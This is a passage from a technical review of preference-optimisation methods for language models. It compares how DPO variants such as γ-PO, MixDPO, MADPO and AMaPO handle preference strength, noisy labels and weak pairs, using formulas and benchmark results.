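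The shares $p_i$ sum to one, so the average margin is always $\gamma_0$. Raising a margin increases the loss less when the pair already has a large gap, so giving those pairs more of the fixed total keeps the loss lower. The second term penalizes unequal margins, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Training then holds the margins constant and takes an ordinary step on the margin loss.

In a batch of two pairs with gaps of 0 and 3, and with $\gamma_0$ and $\tau$ set to 1, γ-PO gives the pair with no gap a margin of 0.74 and the other a margin of 1.26. Compared with a margin of 1 for both, the gradient factor falls from 0.73 to 0.68 for the pair with no gap and rises from 0.12 to 0.15 for the pair with a gap of 3. γ-PO therefore reduces the emphasis that training places on less separated pairs, but the gradient factor for the pair with no gap is still more than four times as large as the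 other.

Sun and colleagues' formula also limits how unequal the margins can be. Setting its derivative to zero shows that

$$\gamma_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma_0}{\tau}\,\sigma(\gamma_i - g_i)\Big)$$

Since $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin is at most $e^{\gamma_0/\tau}$ times the smallest. For Llama-3, Sun and colleagues list a $\gamma_0$ of 0.4 and a $\tau$ of 10, which gives a factor of 1.04. If the listed $\gamma_0$ is meant as a multiple of $\beta$, which is 10 in that run, the factor is 1.49. Either way, the margins are fairly close to uniform.

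Sun and colleagues argue that lowering a pair's margin has the same effect as label smoothing with a larger $\varepsilon$, the assumed share of wrong labels. Their theorem does not quite establish this. It equates the values of the two losses, and for a correctly ranked pair with a lowered margin that gives a negative $\varepsilon$, the opposite of what they intend. Equating the gradients works better:

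$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\sigma(\gamma_0 - g_i) - \sigma(\gamma_i - g_i)}{\sigma(\gamma_0 - g_i) + \sigma(\gamma_0 + g_i)}$$

This is positive whenever the margin is below $\gamma_0$, so the claim is right about the direction. In the two-pair example, the pair with no gap gets an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.04, which is very light smoothing.

The cleanest test applies the method to SimPO, a variant of DPO that already has a fixed margin. SimPO uses no reference model, and its reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token.

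| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2: with γ-PO (%) | Arena-Hard: SimPO (%) | Arena-Hard: with γ-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled and have standard errors of about 1.4 points, so three of those four gains could be due to chance. All eight results improve, though, and the Arena-Hard gains are mostly larger than the error. Gains of 6 points are surprisingly large for such small differences between margins, and separate tuning of each method may account for some of the gains.

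γ-PO also improved DPO, with a jump from 54.3% to 68.4% on Arena-Hard for Qwen. Plain DPO has no margin, however, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of adjusting the margins from the effect of having one. The DPO baseline also seems to have been weak in this case, since a label-smoothing variant reached 65.2%.

Sun and colleagues tested robustness by reversing some labels at random and training Mistral again. The scores below are averages of the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results.

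| Labels reversed | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 |

γ-PO stayed ahead, but it lost slightly more than SimPO as the labels got worse. If its main benefit were protection from bad labels, its lead should have grown. The experiment also reversed clear and close pairs equally often, whereas human errors are concentrated on close ones.

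### The risk of reinforcing early mistakes

A model's gap on a pair depends on what the model has learned so far, so it can differ a lot from how much better the chosen response is. Under DPO, every gap is 0 before the first training step, so γ-PO starts with equal margins. The first updates then determine which pairs appear to be strong preferences.

As with MWPO's weights, if a model learns early to favour length, pairs with a long winner will look strong, and γ-PO will raise their margins. If the model has not yet learned to rank the alcohol pair correctly, γ-PO will lower that pair's margin, as if the label were doubtful. γ-PO can therefore give more influence to labels that agree with the model's mistakes and less to labels that would correct them.

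The limit on the margins also limits this harm. In the two-pair example, an unlearned alcohol pair would lose only about 7% of its push. A smaller $\tau$ would make the margins respond more to the gaps, which could increase both the benefit and the harm. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma's scores rose until $\tau$ reached about 20 and then fell, so a moderate amount of variation between margins seems to work best.

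A direct test would compare the margins with an independent measure of strength, such as human grades, at several points in training. DPO-PoP also takes the size of its margins from the model, but external labels determine which pair is stronger, so it has some protection against this problem.

### Uncertainty-normalized margins

Preference strength and certainty are different things. Annotators may state a strong preference on a vague prompt that others would read differently. Khorasani and colleagues therefore combine a margin based on stated strength with a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt, which is larger where the training signal seems less dependable. They test two ways of combining them:

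$$\text{advantage-only: } \frac{g}{q(x)} - m, \qquad \text{whole-residual: } \frac{g - m}{q(x)}$$

Either expression replaces $g$ in the DPO loss. With a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, the advantage-only expression is positive only when the gap exceeds 2, while the whole-residual expression is positive once the gap exceeds 1.

The whole-residual version works as both a margin and a weight. Its gradient factor is $\frac{1}{q}\,\sigma\big(\frac{m - g}{q}\big)$. With a margin of 1 and a gap of 0, the factor is 0.73 for a scale of 1 and 0.31 for a scale of 2. At a gap of 3, the factors are almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.13. A prompt with a large scale therefore has less influence early in training, when most pairs are below their margins.

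The scale is hard to learn because most prompts have only one pair, and a single pair can never determine it. Khorasani and colleagues prove that comparisons on one prompt determine its scale only if the margins are inconsistent with a single score for each response. Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit every margin, and the scale could be anything. If A beats C by 3, no scores fit all three margins, and the comparisons determine the scale.

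Khorasani and colleagues get around this by pooling prompts. They split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups, then use each pilot to measure the gaps on the group left out of its training. A small network learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. The scale tends to be larger where the pilots' gaps fell short of the margins and smaller where they exceeded them. They caution that the scale may reflect unclear prompts, difficult tasks or errors in the pilots.

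Their third version also divides each response's change in log-probability by its number of tokens. Otherwise a prompt could get a large scale just because its responses vary in length.

They trained Llama models on HelpSteer3 and used a separate reward model to compare each model's answers with those of plain DPO. These are the win rates on 800 held-out prompts:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
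|---|---|---|
| Margin from stated strength | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| ODPO | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| γ-PO applied to DPO | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| Advantage-only | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| Whole-residual | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Whole-residual with length normalization | 61.5 | 65.3 |

The confidence intervals are about ±3.4 points. Among the first three methods, only γ-PO on the smaller model and the stated-strength margin on the larger one were clearly better than plain DPO. Neither gain carried over to the other model, so these results are weak support for margins on their own.

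The length-normalized version did much better. Its answers were about as long as DPO's or slightly shorter, so longer answers cannot explain its lead. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8B model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

Khorasani and colleagues also trained an 8B model with the same margins and length normalization but a scale fixed at 1. It won 56.6% of comparisons with DPO, compared with 65.3% for the full method, so learning the scale apparently added 8.7 points. Without length normalization, though, learning the scale raised the win rate only from 54.8% to 55.8%. It seems to help much only when length no longer distorts the gaps.

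These results need replication. Each model comes from a single random seed, and the intervals cover only the choice of prompts. Khorasani and colleagues did not tune every baseline thoroughly. The β-DPO baseline won only 8.7% of comparisons on the larger model, although Sun and colleagues found it slightly better than DPO. The proposed method also requires five extra training runs to fit the scale. However, the 8B version kept most of its lead on the 800 prompts after Khorasani and colleagues selected it on a separate set of 400, where it won 68.0% of comparisons.

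### Uncalibrated strength labels

Margins and weights convert grades such as "much better" into numbers, but annotators may not use the grades the same way, as the difference between HelpSteer3's two vendors suggests. The same pair could then get a margin of 2 or 1 depending on who labelled it.

Averaging preference strengths across several annotators helps. In HelpSteer2, the averaged strengths had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. The two measures are not independent, though, because the annotators scored both responses just before stating their preference.

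A miscalibrated margin probably does more lasting damage than a miscalibrated weight, because doubling a pair's margin changes its optimal gap, while doubling its weight only doubles its influence on training. Khorasani and colleagues' scale does not solve this problem, because it varies by prompt and not by annotator.

### Strong pairs that the model has already learned

Another objection is that strong pairs don't need extra influence. After SFT, a model may already prefer sensible advice to a suggestion to drink alcohol, and what many strong pairs have in common is easy to learn. On this view, training should concentrate on pairs with small gaps, as some data-selection methods do.

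The objection applies more to margins than to weights. Once a strong pair reaches a gap of 4, the model's implied probability for the chosen response is already 98%. A weight of 3 adds almost nothing at that point, while a margin of 3 keeps the gradient at more than half its size at the start of plain DPO. Much of the extra gap may come from making a bad response even less likely, which does little to improve the text the model writes.

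However, DPO's implicit gap starts at 0 even for a pair that the reference model ranks correctly, so neither the gap nor the loss reflects that correct ranking. Giving strong pairs more influence may also protect a correct general lesson from noisy weak labels, as in the length example. Whether it does depends on how often strong and weak pairs conflict, which none of these experiments measured.

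### Sensitivity caused by strong preferences

Very strong preferences can also make a model's judgments of other pairs unstable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) derives this from the Bradley–Terry model, where any two preferences that share a response determine the preference between the other two responses.

With their numbers applied to the work-stress example, suppose 99% of annotators prefer hiking to alcohol and 98% prefer stretching to alcohol. The corresponding reward gaps are 4.6 and 3.9, so hiking should beat stretching by 0.7, or 67% of the time. Now suppose that training changes the first preference by about one percentage point. At 98.01%, hiking and stretching come out even. At 99.99%, the gap between hiking and alcohol is 9.2, and the model prefers hiking to stretching 99.5% of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli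 print 96% for this case, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

This happens because a tiny change in probability near 0% or 100% corresponds to a large change in reward. In the example, the inferred preference changes about 22 times as fast as the preference for hiking over alcohol. If all probabilities are equally likely, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that a change more than doubles in about 7% of combinations and grows more than twentyfold in fewer than 0.1%. But a dataset with many clear preferences will contain more of these extreme cases.

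Margins make this worse because they are designed to produce larger gaps. They also spread calibration errors to other pairs. Suppose one annotator calls hiking "much better" than alcohol, for a margin of 3, and another calls stretching "better" than alcohol, for a margin of 2. The one-point difference between hiking and stretching implies that 73% of people prefer hiking, even if everyone likes the two equally. Weights do not create this shift because they leave each pair's best gap unchanged.

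The theory assumes a model fits every preference exactly, and it concerns probabilities, not generated text. Rewards are no more sensitive at large gaps than at small ones, because raising the reward of hiking by 1 always widens its gap with stretching by 1. Xu and Kankanhalli therefore identify a possible weakness without showing how often it affects a trained model. But their example shows why a dataset of only strong preferences can leave close comparisons poorly determined. Labels that compare hiking with stretching directly, even noisy ones, would limit how far the inferred preference could shift.

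## Removing weak pairs, keeping them or training on them differently

The simplest way to handle a weak pair is to delete it. Suppose 10 strong labels, each correct 88% of the time, and 10 weak labels, each correct 55% of the time, all address one question, such as whether longer advice is better. Among the strong labels, correct ones outnumber wrong ones by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Adding the weak labels raises the average surplus by 13%, to 8.6, but raises the standard deviation by 83%, to 3.8. A model trained on all 20 labels with equal weight therefore learns a less reliable answer than one trained on only the 10 strong labels.

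Removing weak pairs looks much worse when they cover something the strong pairs don't, such as the choice between hiking and stretching. Whether removal helps therefore depends on how much the two sets overlap, which a developer can only find out by experiment.

### Filtering pairs by their gap

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' ratings. They sampled 5,000 pairs from each group and ran DPO on each sample, starting from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap shrank, both with and without length control. Training on the weak pairs also reduced the loss more slowly and separated the chosen and rejected responses less.

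This is good evidence that a strong pair is more useful than a weak one. It doesn't show that weak pairs do harm, because no model in the experiment trained on a mixture of strong and weak pairs. A developer who already has the strong pairs needs to know what effect adding the weak ones would have.

In a related test, the same researchers ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7–2.9%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 3.3–4.2%. The results were similar whether both responses were good or both were bad. Tied pairs apparently neither help nor harm a model much, at least in such small numbers.

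SelectiveDPO, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025, discards the pairs with the highest DPO loss on validation, which are those with small or negative implicit reward gaps. When Pang and colleagues re-ran it on UltraFeedback, it scored slightly below plain DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B (8.9% against 9.4%) and slightly above it for Qwen2.5-7B (3.1% against 2.4%). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it scored 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. A drop this large looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of filtering, and Pang and colleagues were proposing a competing method.

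Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO* (reward margin optimization), filter pairs by comparing each pair's gap before and after training. The gap is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with no reference model. They first train a proxy model on the whole dataset. They remove a pair if its gap started negative and became more negative, since the rest of the data evidently favored the opposite label. They then randomly remove some of the pairs whose gap is still close to zero in the proxy model.

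(The formula they print for the second step does the reverse and keeps the small gaps. This is probably a sign error. Their gaps have a standard deviation of about 140, so with their threshold of 14 the printed formula would discard most of the data, whereas they report discarding 6%.)

They also tried keeping every pair and rearranging the batches so that each contained a wide range of gaps. The table gives length-controlled win rates against each model's earlier version, after training on 8,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data.

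| Model | DPO (%) | With filter (%) | With rearranged batches (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 54.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 |

The filter helped all four models, but rearranging the batches helped them about as much without discarding any data. On rearranged batches, the filter added only 0.9 points on average, less than the error of about 1.75 points on the raw win rates. Part of the benefit of removing pairs may therefore come from steadier updates. When Ru and colleagues varied the share of pairs they removed for the smallest model, the win rate peaked at 10% and fell when they removed more.

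Their measure only loosely tracks preference strength. A long response usually has a much lower total log-probability than a short one, so a gap near zero may just mean the two responses are similar in length.

To build the UltraMix dataset from five public ones, Djuhera and colleagues kept a pair only if an independent reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one, however small the gap. They also required a well-written prompt and a fairly high reward for the chosen response. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the largest of the five sources.

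Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.0 across 14 benchmarks after training on TuluDPO and 54.2 after training on the filtered set. Adding 20,000 pairs to the filtered set, mostly mathematics and code, raised the average to 56.0. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6 with TuluDPO, 60.5 with the filtered set and 62.1 with the added pairs. For both models, adding well-chosen pairs raised the average more than filtering did. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following, so they don't directly measure how well the models give advice or write stories.

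### DPO on clear pairs and SFT on weak ones

Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which keeps the weak pairs but stops comparing their two responses. It sorts UltraFeedback from the largest rating gap to the smallest and runs DPO on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 remaining pairs. For a chosen response of $T$ tokens, the loss in this second stage is

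$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the response and $y_{w,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The rejected response does not appear. On the hiking pair, the model learns to write the hiking advice but doesn't learn that hiking beats stretching. A reversed label then does little damage, because stretching would also have been good text to imitate. SFT also avoids likelihood displacement on these pairs.

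| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

MixDPO also raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.5% to 29.5%. With Llama-3-8B and a dataset of 7,000 pairs from Argilla, MixDPO scored 9.2%, compared with 2.9% for DPO. Its gains on this benchmark are therefore fairly consistent.

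Llama-3-8B gained five points on AlpacaEval but lost nearly four on Arena-Hard, although GPT-4.1 judged both. A general improvement in writing should have raised both scores. Perhaps imitating ordinary chat answers helps with AlpacaEval's instructions and weakens something that DPO had taught the model about the requests in Arena-Hard, but no experiment tests this.

Pang and colleagues credit the SFT stage with countering DPO's tendency towards long answers. But after MixDPO, Llama-3-8B's raw win rate is 22 points above its length-controlled win rate, compared with 7 points after DPO, which suggests that its answers are still long. Both could be true if the DPO stage lengthens the answers a lot and the SFT stage shortens them a little.

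MixDPO is very sensitive to the cutoff between clear and weak pairs:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| SFT on 7,387 pairs (gap below 0.5) | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| SFT on 18,653 pairs (gap below 1) | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| SFT on 30,653 pairs (gap below 1.5) | 3.8 | 2.6 |

At a cutoff of 1.5, the length-controlled win rate returns to its level before preference training. One possible reason is that DPO needs the pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5. Another is that imitating UltraFeedback's responses too much damages the model. A separate test supports this second explanation, since SFT on every chosen response, without DPO, lowered the length-controlled win rate to 0.3%. Under either explanation, the results support removing only about the weakest eighth of the dataset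 from DPO.

Pang and colleagues compared three ways to follow the same DPO stage: continuing with DPO on the weak pairs, stopping, and switching to SFT on them. Switching to SFT gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, with little loss in raw win rate. The model therefore benefits from the weak pairs themselves, not just from skipping DPO on them, but they may only be useful as decent text to imitate. Running the SFT stage on chosen responses from strong pairs would have shown whether weak pairs are especially useful for SFT.

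In a further test, the researchers swapped the weakest tenth of the pairs with the next-weakest tenth, so that DPO trained on the weakest and SFT on the next-weakest. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. They present this as a sign of robustness, since 8.7% is close to the score of other methods. But neighbouring tenths should differ only slightly in rating gap, so a drop of almost six points is large. Either the very weakest pairs are unusually bad for DPO, or the results vary widely between training runs. The standard errors of about one point reflect the sample of test prompts, not the variation between runs.

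The choice of measure may matter less than it first appears. Sorting by reward-model gap gave Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of only 7.1%, but that run used a learning rate ten times lower. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sorting by reward-model gap worked about as well as sorting by rating gap (29.0% against 29.5%).

### Giving pairs with small gaps more influence

Some researchers believe that DPO wastes effort on obvious preferences and learns too little from subtle ones. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, proposes a method called MADPO, which first trains a reward model and uses its gap $h$ to set a pair weight:

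$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

The number $c$ is greater than 1 when the gap is close to zero and less than 1 when it is large. These are the weights with $c$ fixed at 4:

| Reward-model gap | −3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair weight | 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.05 |

A small gap raises a pair's influence by up to 42%, but only if the reward model scores the preferred response higher. If it scores that response slightly lower, the weight drops towards zero, so MADPO also filters out labels that look wrong. If it scores the response lower by more than a set limit, the weight returns to 1, so, oddly, the pairs with the largest negative gaps keep their full influence. Rho adds this rule because the weight would otherwise explode at large negative gaps, where $c$ is below 1.

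Averaging over many annotators shows how the weight changes the best implicit reward gap. A share $\sigma(h)$ of them choose response A, and multiplying that share by the weight gives $\sigma(c\,h)$. For B, the result is $\sigma(-c\,h)$, so the weighted votes look like those of a population with a gap of $c\,h$. With $c = 4$, the target gap for a 55% preference rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the model learns a gap that implies 69% of annotators prefer A. MADPO therefore overstates weak preferences by design, while a soft label is meant to reproduce them accurately.

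Rho tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. A language model compared the summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. MADPO's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Its lead over β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, was 2 to 11 points.

To find out which part of the method was responsible, Rho compared partial versions with the model before preference training. DPO had a net lead of 42 to 45 points. Lowering the influence of large gaps raised this to between 48 and 52, and changing only the weights of small gaps raised it to between 80 and 83. The small-gap version both increases the weight of subtle preferences and nearly deletes the pairs on which the reward model mildly contradicts the label, and the experiment does not separate these two changes.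 The weights increase by at most 42%, which seems too little to explain such a large effect, so the deletions may well account for much of it. A version that increased the weights of small positive gaps and left those of small negative gaps unchanged would separate the two.

Deng and colleagues, in *AMaPO*, use a gap from the model in training. For each pair, $r$ is $\beta$ times the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and the rejected response. If $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r$ in the batch, the target margin $m$ is

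$$m = \begin{cases} \beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu$$

Suppose that $\mu$ and $s$ are both 1 and $\beta$ is 3, the best value in the paper's tests. A pair with $r = 0.9$ gets a margin of 3.3 and a gradient factor of 0.92, while a pair with $r = 1.1$ gets no margin and a factor of 0.25. AMaPO thus splits each batch sharply at its average, $\mu$, training strongly on the pairs below it and mostly leaving alone the pairs above it. If $\mu$ is negative, which is possible early in training, the formula as printed gives margins to the pairs above the average instead.

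On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO had higher scores than SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair:

| Model | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | AMaPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18.2 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.1 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 34.5 |

Setting the margin to zero for well-ranked pairs does not always help. Without this step, Llama-3-8B fell to 22.3%, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose to 48.6%, above its result with the full method. The instruct model had trained on pairs of its own responses and the other model on UltraFeedback's original pairs, so the best way to treat well-ranked pairs may depend on where the responses come from.

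AMaPO also ranked subtle pairs slightly better. RM-Bench tests whether a model prefers the better response when that response has a better, equal or worse style. After DPO, Llama-3-8B was right 91.6% of the time when the better response also had the better style, but only 15.0% of the time when it had the worse style. On the latter pairs, SimPO reached 23.3% and AMaPO 25.4%. All three models were well below the 50% expected by chance on these pairs, which suggests that they had learned style more thoroughly than quality.

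### What the methods disagree about

A "small gap" has a different meaning in each of these methods:

| Method | Source of the gap | Meaning of a small or negative gap | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixDPO (Pang and colleagues) | Dataset ratings | The rater scored the two responses almost equally | SFT replaces DPO |
| UltraMix (Djuhera and colleagues) | Separate reward model | If negative, the reward model contradicts the label | Removal if negative |
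| MADPO (Rho) | Separate reward model | If positive, a subtle preference; if negative, a doubtful label | Higher weight if positive, lower if mildly negative |
| RMO (Ru and colleagues) | Trained proxy model | The pair remained hard to separate, or its label went against the other data | Removal of some pairs |
| AMaPO (Deng and colleagues) | Model in training | The model has not learned the pair yet | Larger target margin |

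Much of the conflict disappears when we compare how the methods treat the same pair. The alcohol pair has a large rating gap, so MixDPO would class it as easy and train on it with DPO. Early in training the model may not yet separate the two responses, so AMaPO would class the pair as hard and give it a large margin. Both methods therefore emphasize it. MADPO and UltraMix also have similar effects on most labels that a reward model contradicts, since MADPO reduces their weight and UltraMix removes them.

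RMO and AMaPO seem harder to reconcile, because both measure the gap in the language model's own probabilities. They differ partly in when they measure it. RMO does so after a proxy model has trained on all the data. A pair the model still hasn't separated by then is more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled than one it hasn't separated halfway through, which may just need more training. AMaPO does not distinguish these cases, so it would keep increasing the pressure on a mislabelled pair for as long as the model ranked it low. γ-PO, which gives larger margins to pairs that already have large gaps, has the opposite weakness.

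When a pair has a small positive gap under an outside measure, MADPO strengthens its effect on training, whereas MixDPO removes it from DPO. Each method beat plain DPO in its own paper, but on different tasks. Summaries of Reddit posts succeed or fail in similar ways, so what a model learns from one subtle comparison may apply to hundreds of others. UltraFeedback's requests vary widely, so a slight preference between two pieces of advice may not help much with the next prompt. If this explains both results, weak pairs should be most useful in narrow tasks, but nobody has yet tried both methods on both kinds of data.

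*Less is More* can do well by avoiding pairs with small implicit reward gaps, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* can do well by selecting them. Naming the measure also doesn't explain how both can succeed. A pair can have a small implicit gap because the model hasn't learned the clear preference it shows, or because the pair has nothing to teach. The proportions of these two kinds of pair will vary with the dataset and the model used to compute the gap, so both rules could work in their own settings.

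A second measure could separate the two cases. If the gap between the two responses is large according to annotators or a reward model but small according to the language model, the pair probably shows a clear preference that the language model has not yet learned, and both sides have reason to keep it. If both gaps are small, the pair is probably close to a tie. However, the reward model can be wrong, as it was in Huang and colleagues' example of a pair whose two gaps had opposite signs.

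### Consistent differences between poor responses

A preference between two poor responses can still be strong. If one response contains two factual errors and the other six, the first is clearly better, even though neither is worth imitating. Geng and colleagues call this difference in quality a "delta" and hypothesize that a model can learn from it even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes.

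One study removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on what was left. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, since it was learning to imitate weaker models. DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5. The 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score was 24.9 before training, 8.9 with SFT and 26.3 with DPO.

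In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an open recipe for training a chat model. The original recipe collects responses from many strong models and uses GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, without using a judge to evaluate the pairs.

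| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (rejected responses) | 45.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (chosen responses) | 57.5 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B after SFT | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Tülu-3-8B after DPO on the original pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 36.1 |

The trained model scored twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as the model that had written its chosen responses. The approach also worked with OLMo 2, another open model family. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averaged 55.0 when trained on the Qwen pairs and 54.8 when trained on the recipe's own data.

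In the Qwen pairs, the larger model's response was labelled as better, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of cases. Relabelling the data with GPT-4o's verdicts gave an average of 62.9, no better than the original 63.4, though the two versions differed on AlpacaEval 2. Errors in a fifth of the pairs apparently did little harm to the average because the preferences in the remaining pairs were consistent.

To find out how large the difference has to be, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen models of different sizes in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate their responses from 1 to 5. Scores rose with the average gap between the two models until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pang and colleagues would consider a single pair with that gap barely above weak. But 0.55 is an average over a whole dataset, in which one model is better than the other in much the same ways across prompts.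 The weakest pairs in UltraFeedback come from varying combinations of models and don't differ in such a consistent way.

The model got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model can write, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. A dataset of excellent responses that are close in quality can therefore be worse for training than a dataset of mediocre responses that clearly differ in quality.

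They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. A classifier here is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity $\alpha$ with the vector that gives the right answers. The trained student starts at $\alpha_0$, the better teacher has $\alpha_c$, and the worse one $\alpha_r$. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, which helps if

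$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

Teachers with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time, while a student with a similarity of 0.6 is right 70% of the time. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the better teacher is right in only 57% of the cases where they disagree, so each label is about as unreliable as a weak preference. The left-hand side of the condition is still 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. With 100 dimensions, about 3% of random teacher pairs would violate the condition, and with 1,000 almost none would.

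This explains how thousands of unreliable labels can together provide a useful training signal, but it depends on the errors being unrelated. If the better teacher and the student are both biased toward long answers, the overlap is positive and grows with that shared bias. Training can then reinforce the bias faster than it improves the answers.

### What a filter can remove along with the noise

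Filters change the mix of topics as well as the quality of the labels. In Djuhera and colleagues' first filtered set, requests for information made up 28.5% of the pairs and reasoning made up 5.8%, compared with 48.6% and 19.0% in TuluDPO. Llama-3.1-8B's score on an instruction-following test dropped from 80.4 to 79.4. After the researchers added pairs back, including some with less well-written prompts, the score rose to 81.1.

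The percentages are rough. Elsewhere the paper puts information requests at 38% of TuluDPO, and the last addition of 3,000 pairs was too small to raise their share as much as reported. The filter also used several criteria at once, so the gap may not be the only cause. But reward models' preferences match the labels more often on code than on general requests, so a filter that requires a match will tend to keep code and discard open-ended writing.

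Rare topics may also suffer because a model learns each pair partly from similar pairs, and a rare topic has few of them. The implicit gap for pairs on that topic will grow slowly even if every label is clear, so a filter such as SelectiveDPO or RMO could wrongly classify them as ambiguous.

Removing labels that contradict a reward model can erase minority views. Suppose that 1,000 annotators compare brief and thorough answers, and 800 prefer the thorough ones. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to favour thoroughness. If a filter then removes every label that contradicts the reward model, the data will look cleaner, but only because the 200 votes for brevity are gone and the remaining 800 are unanimous. The optimal implicit reward gap for DPO rises from 1.4 with all the labels to infinity after filtering.

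Such cases are probably common, because Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements between annotators to taste. A filter may still raise the average win rate, since most judges will share the majority's taste. To detect the loss, researchers would have to score the filtered model separately with readers who share the minority's taste.

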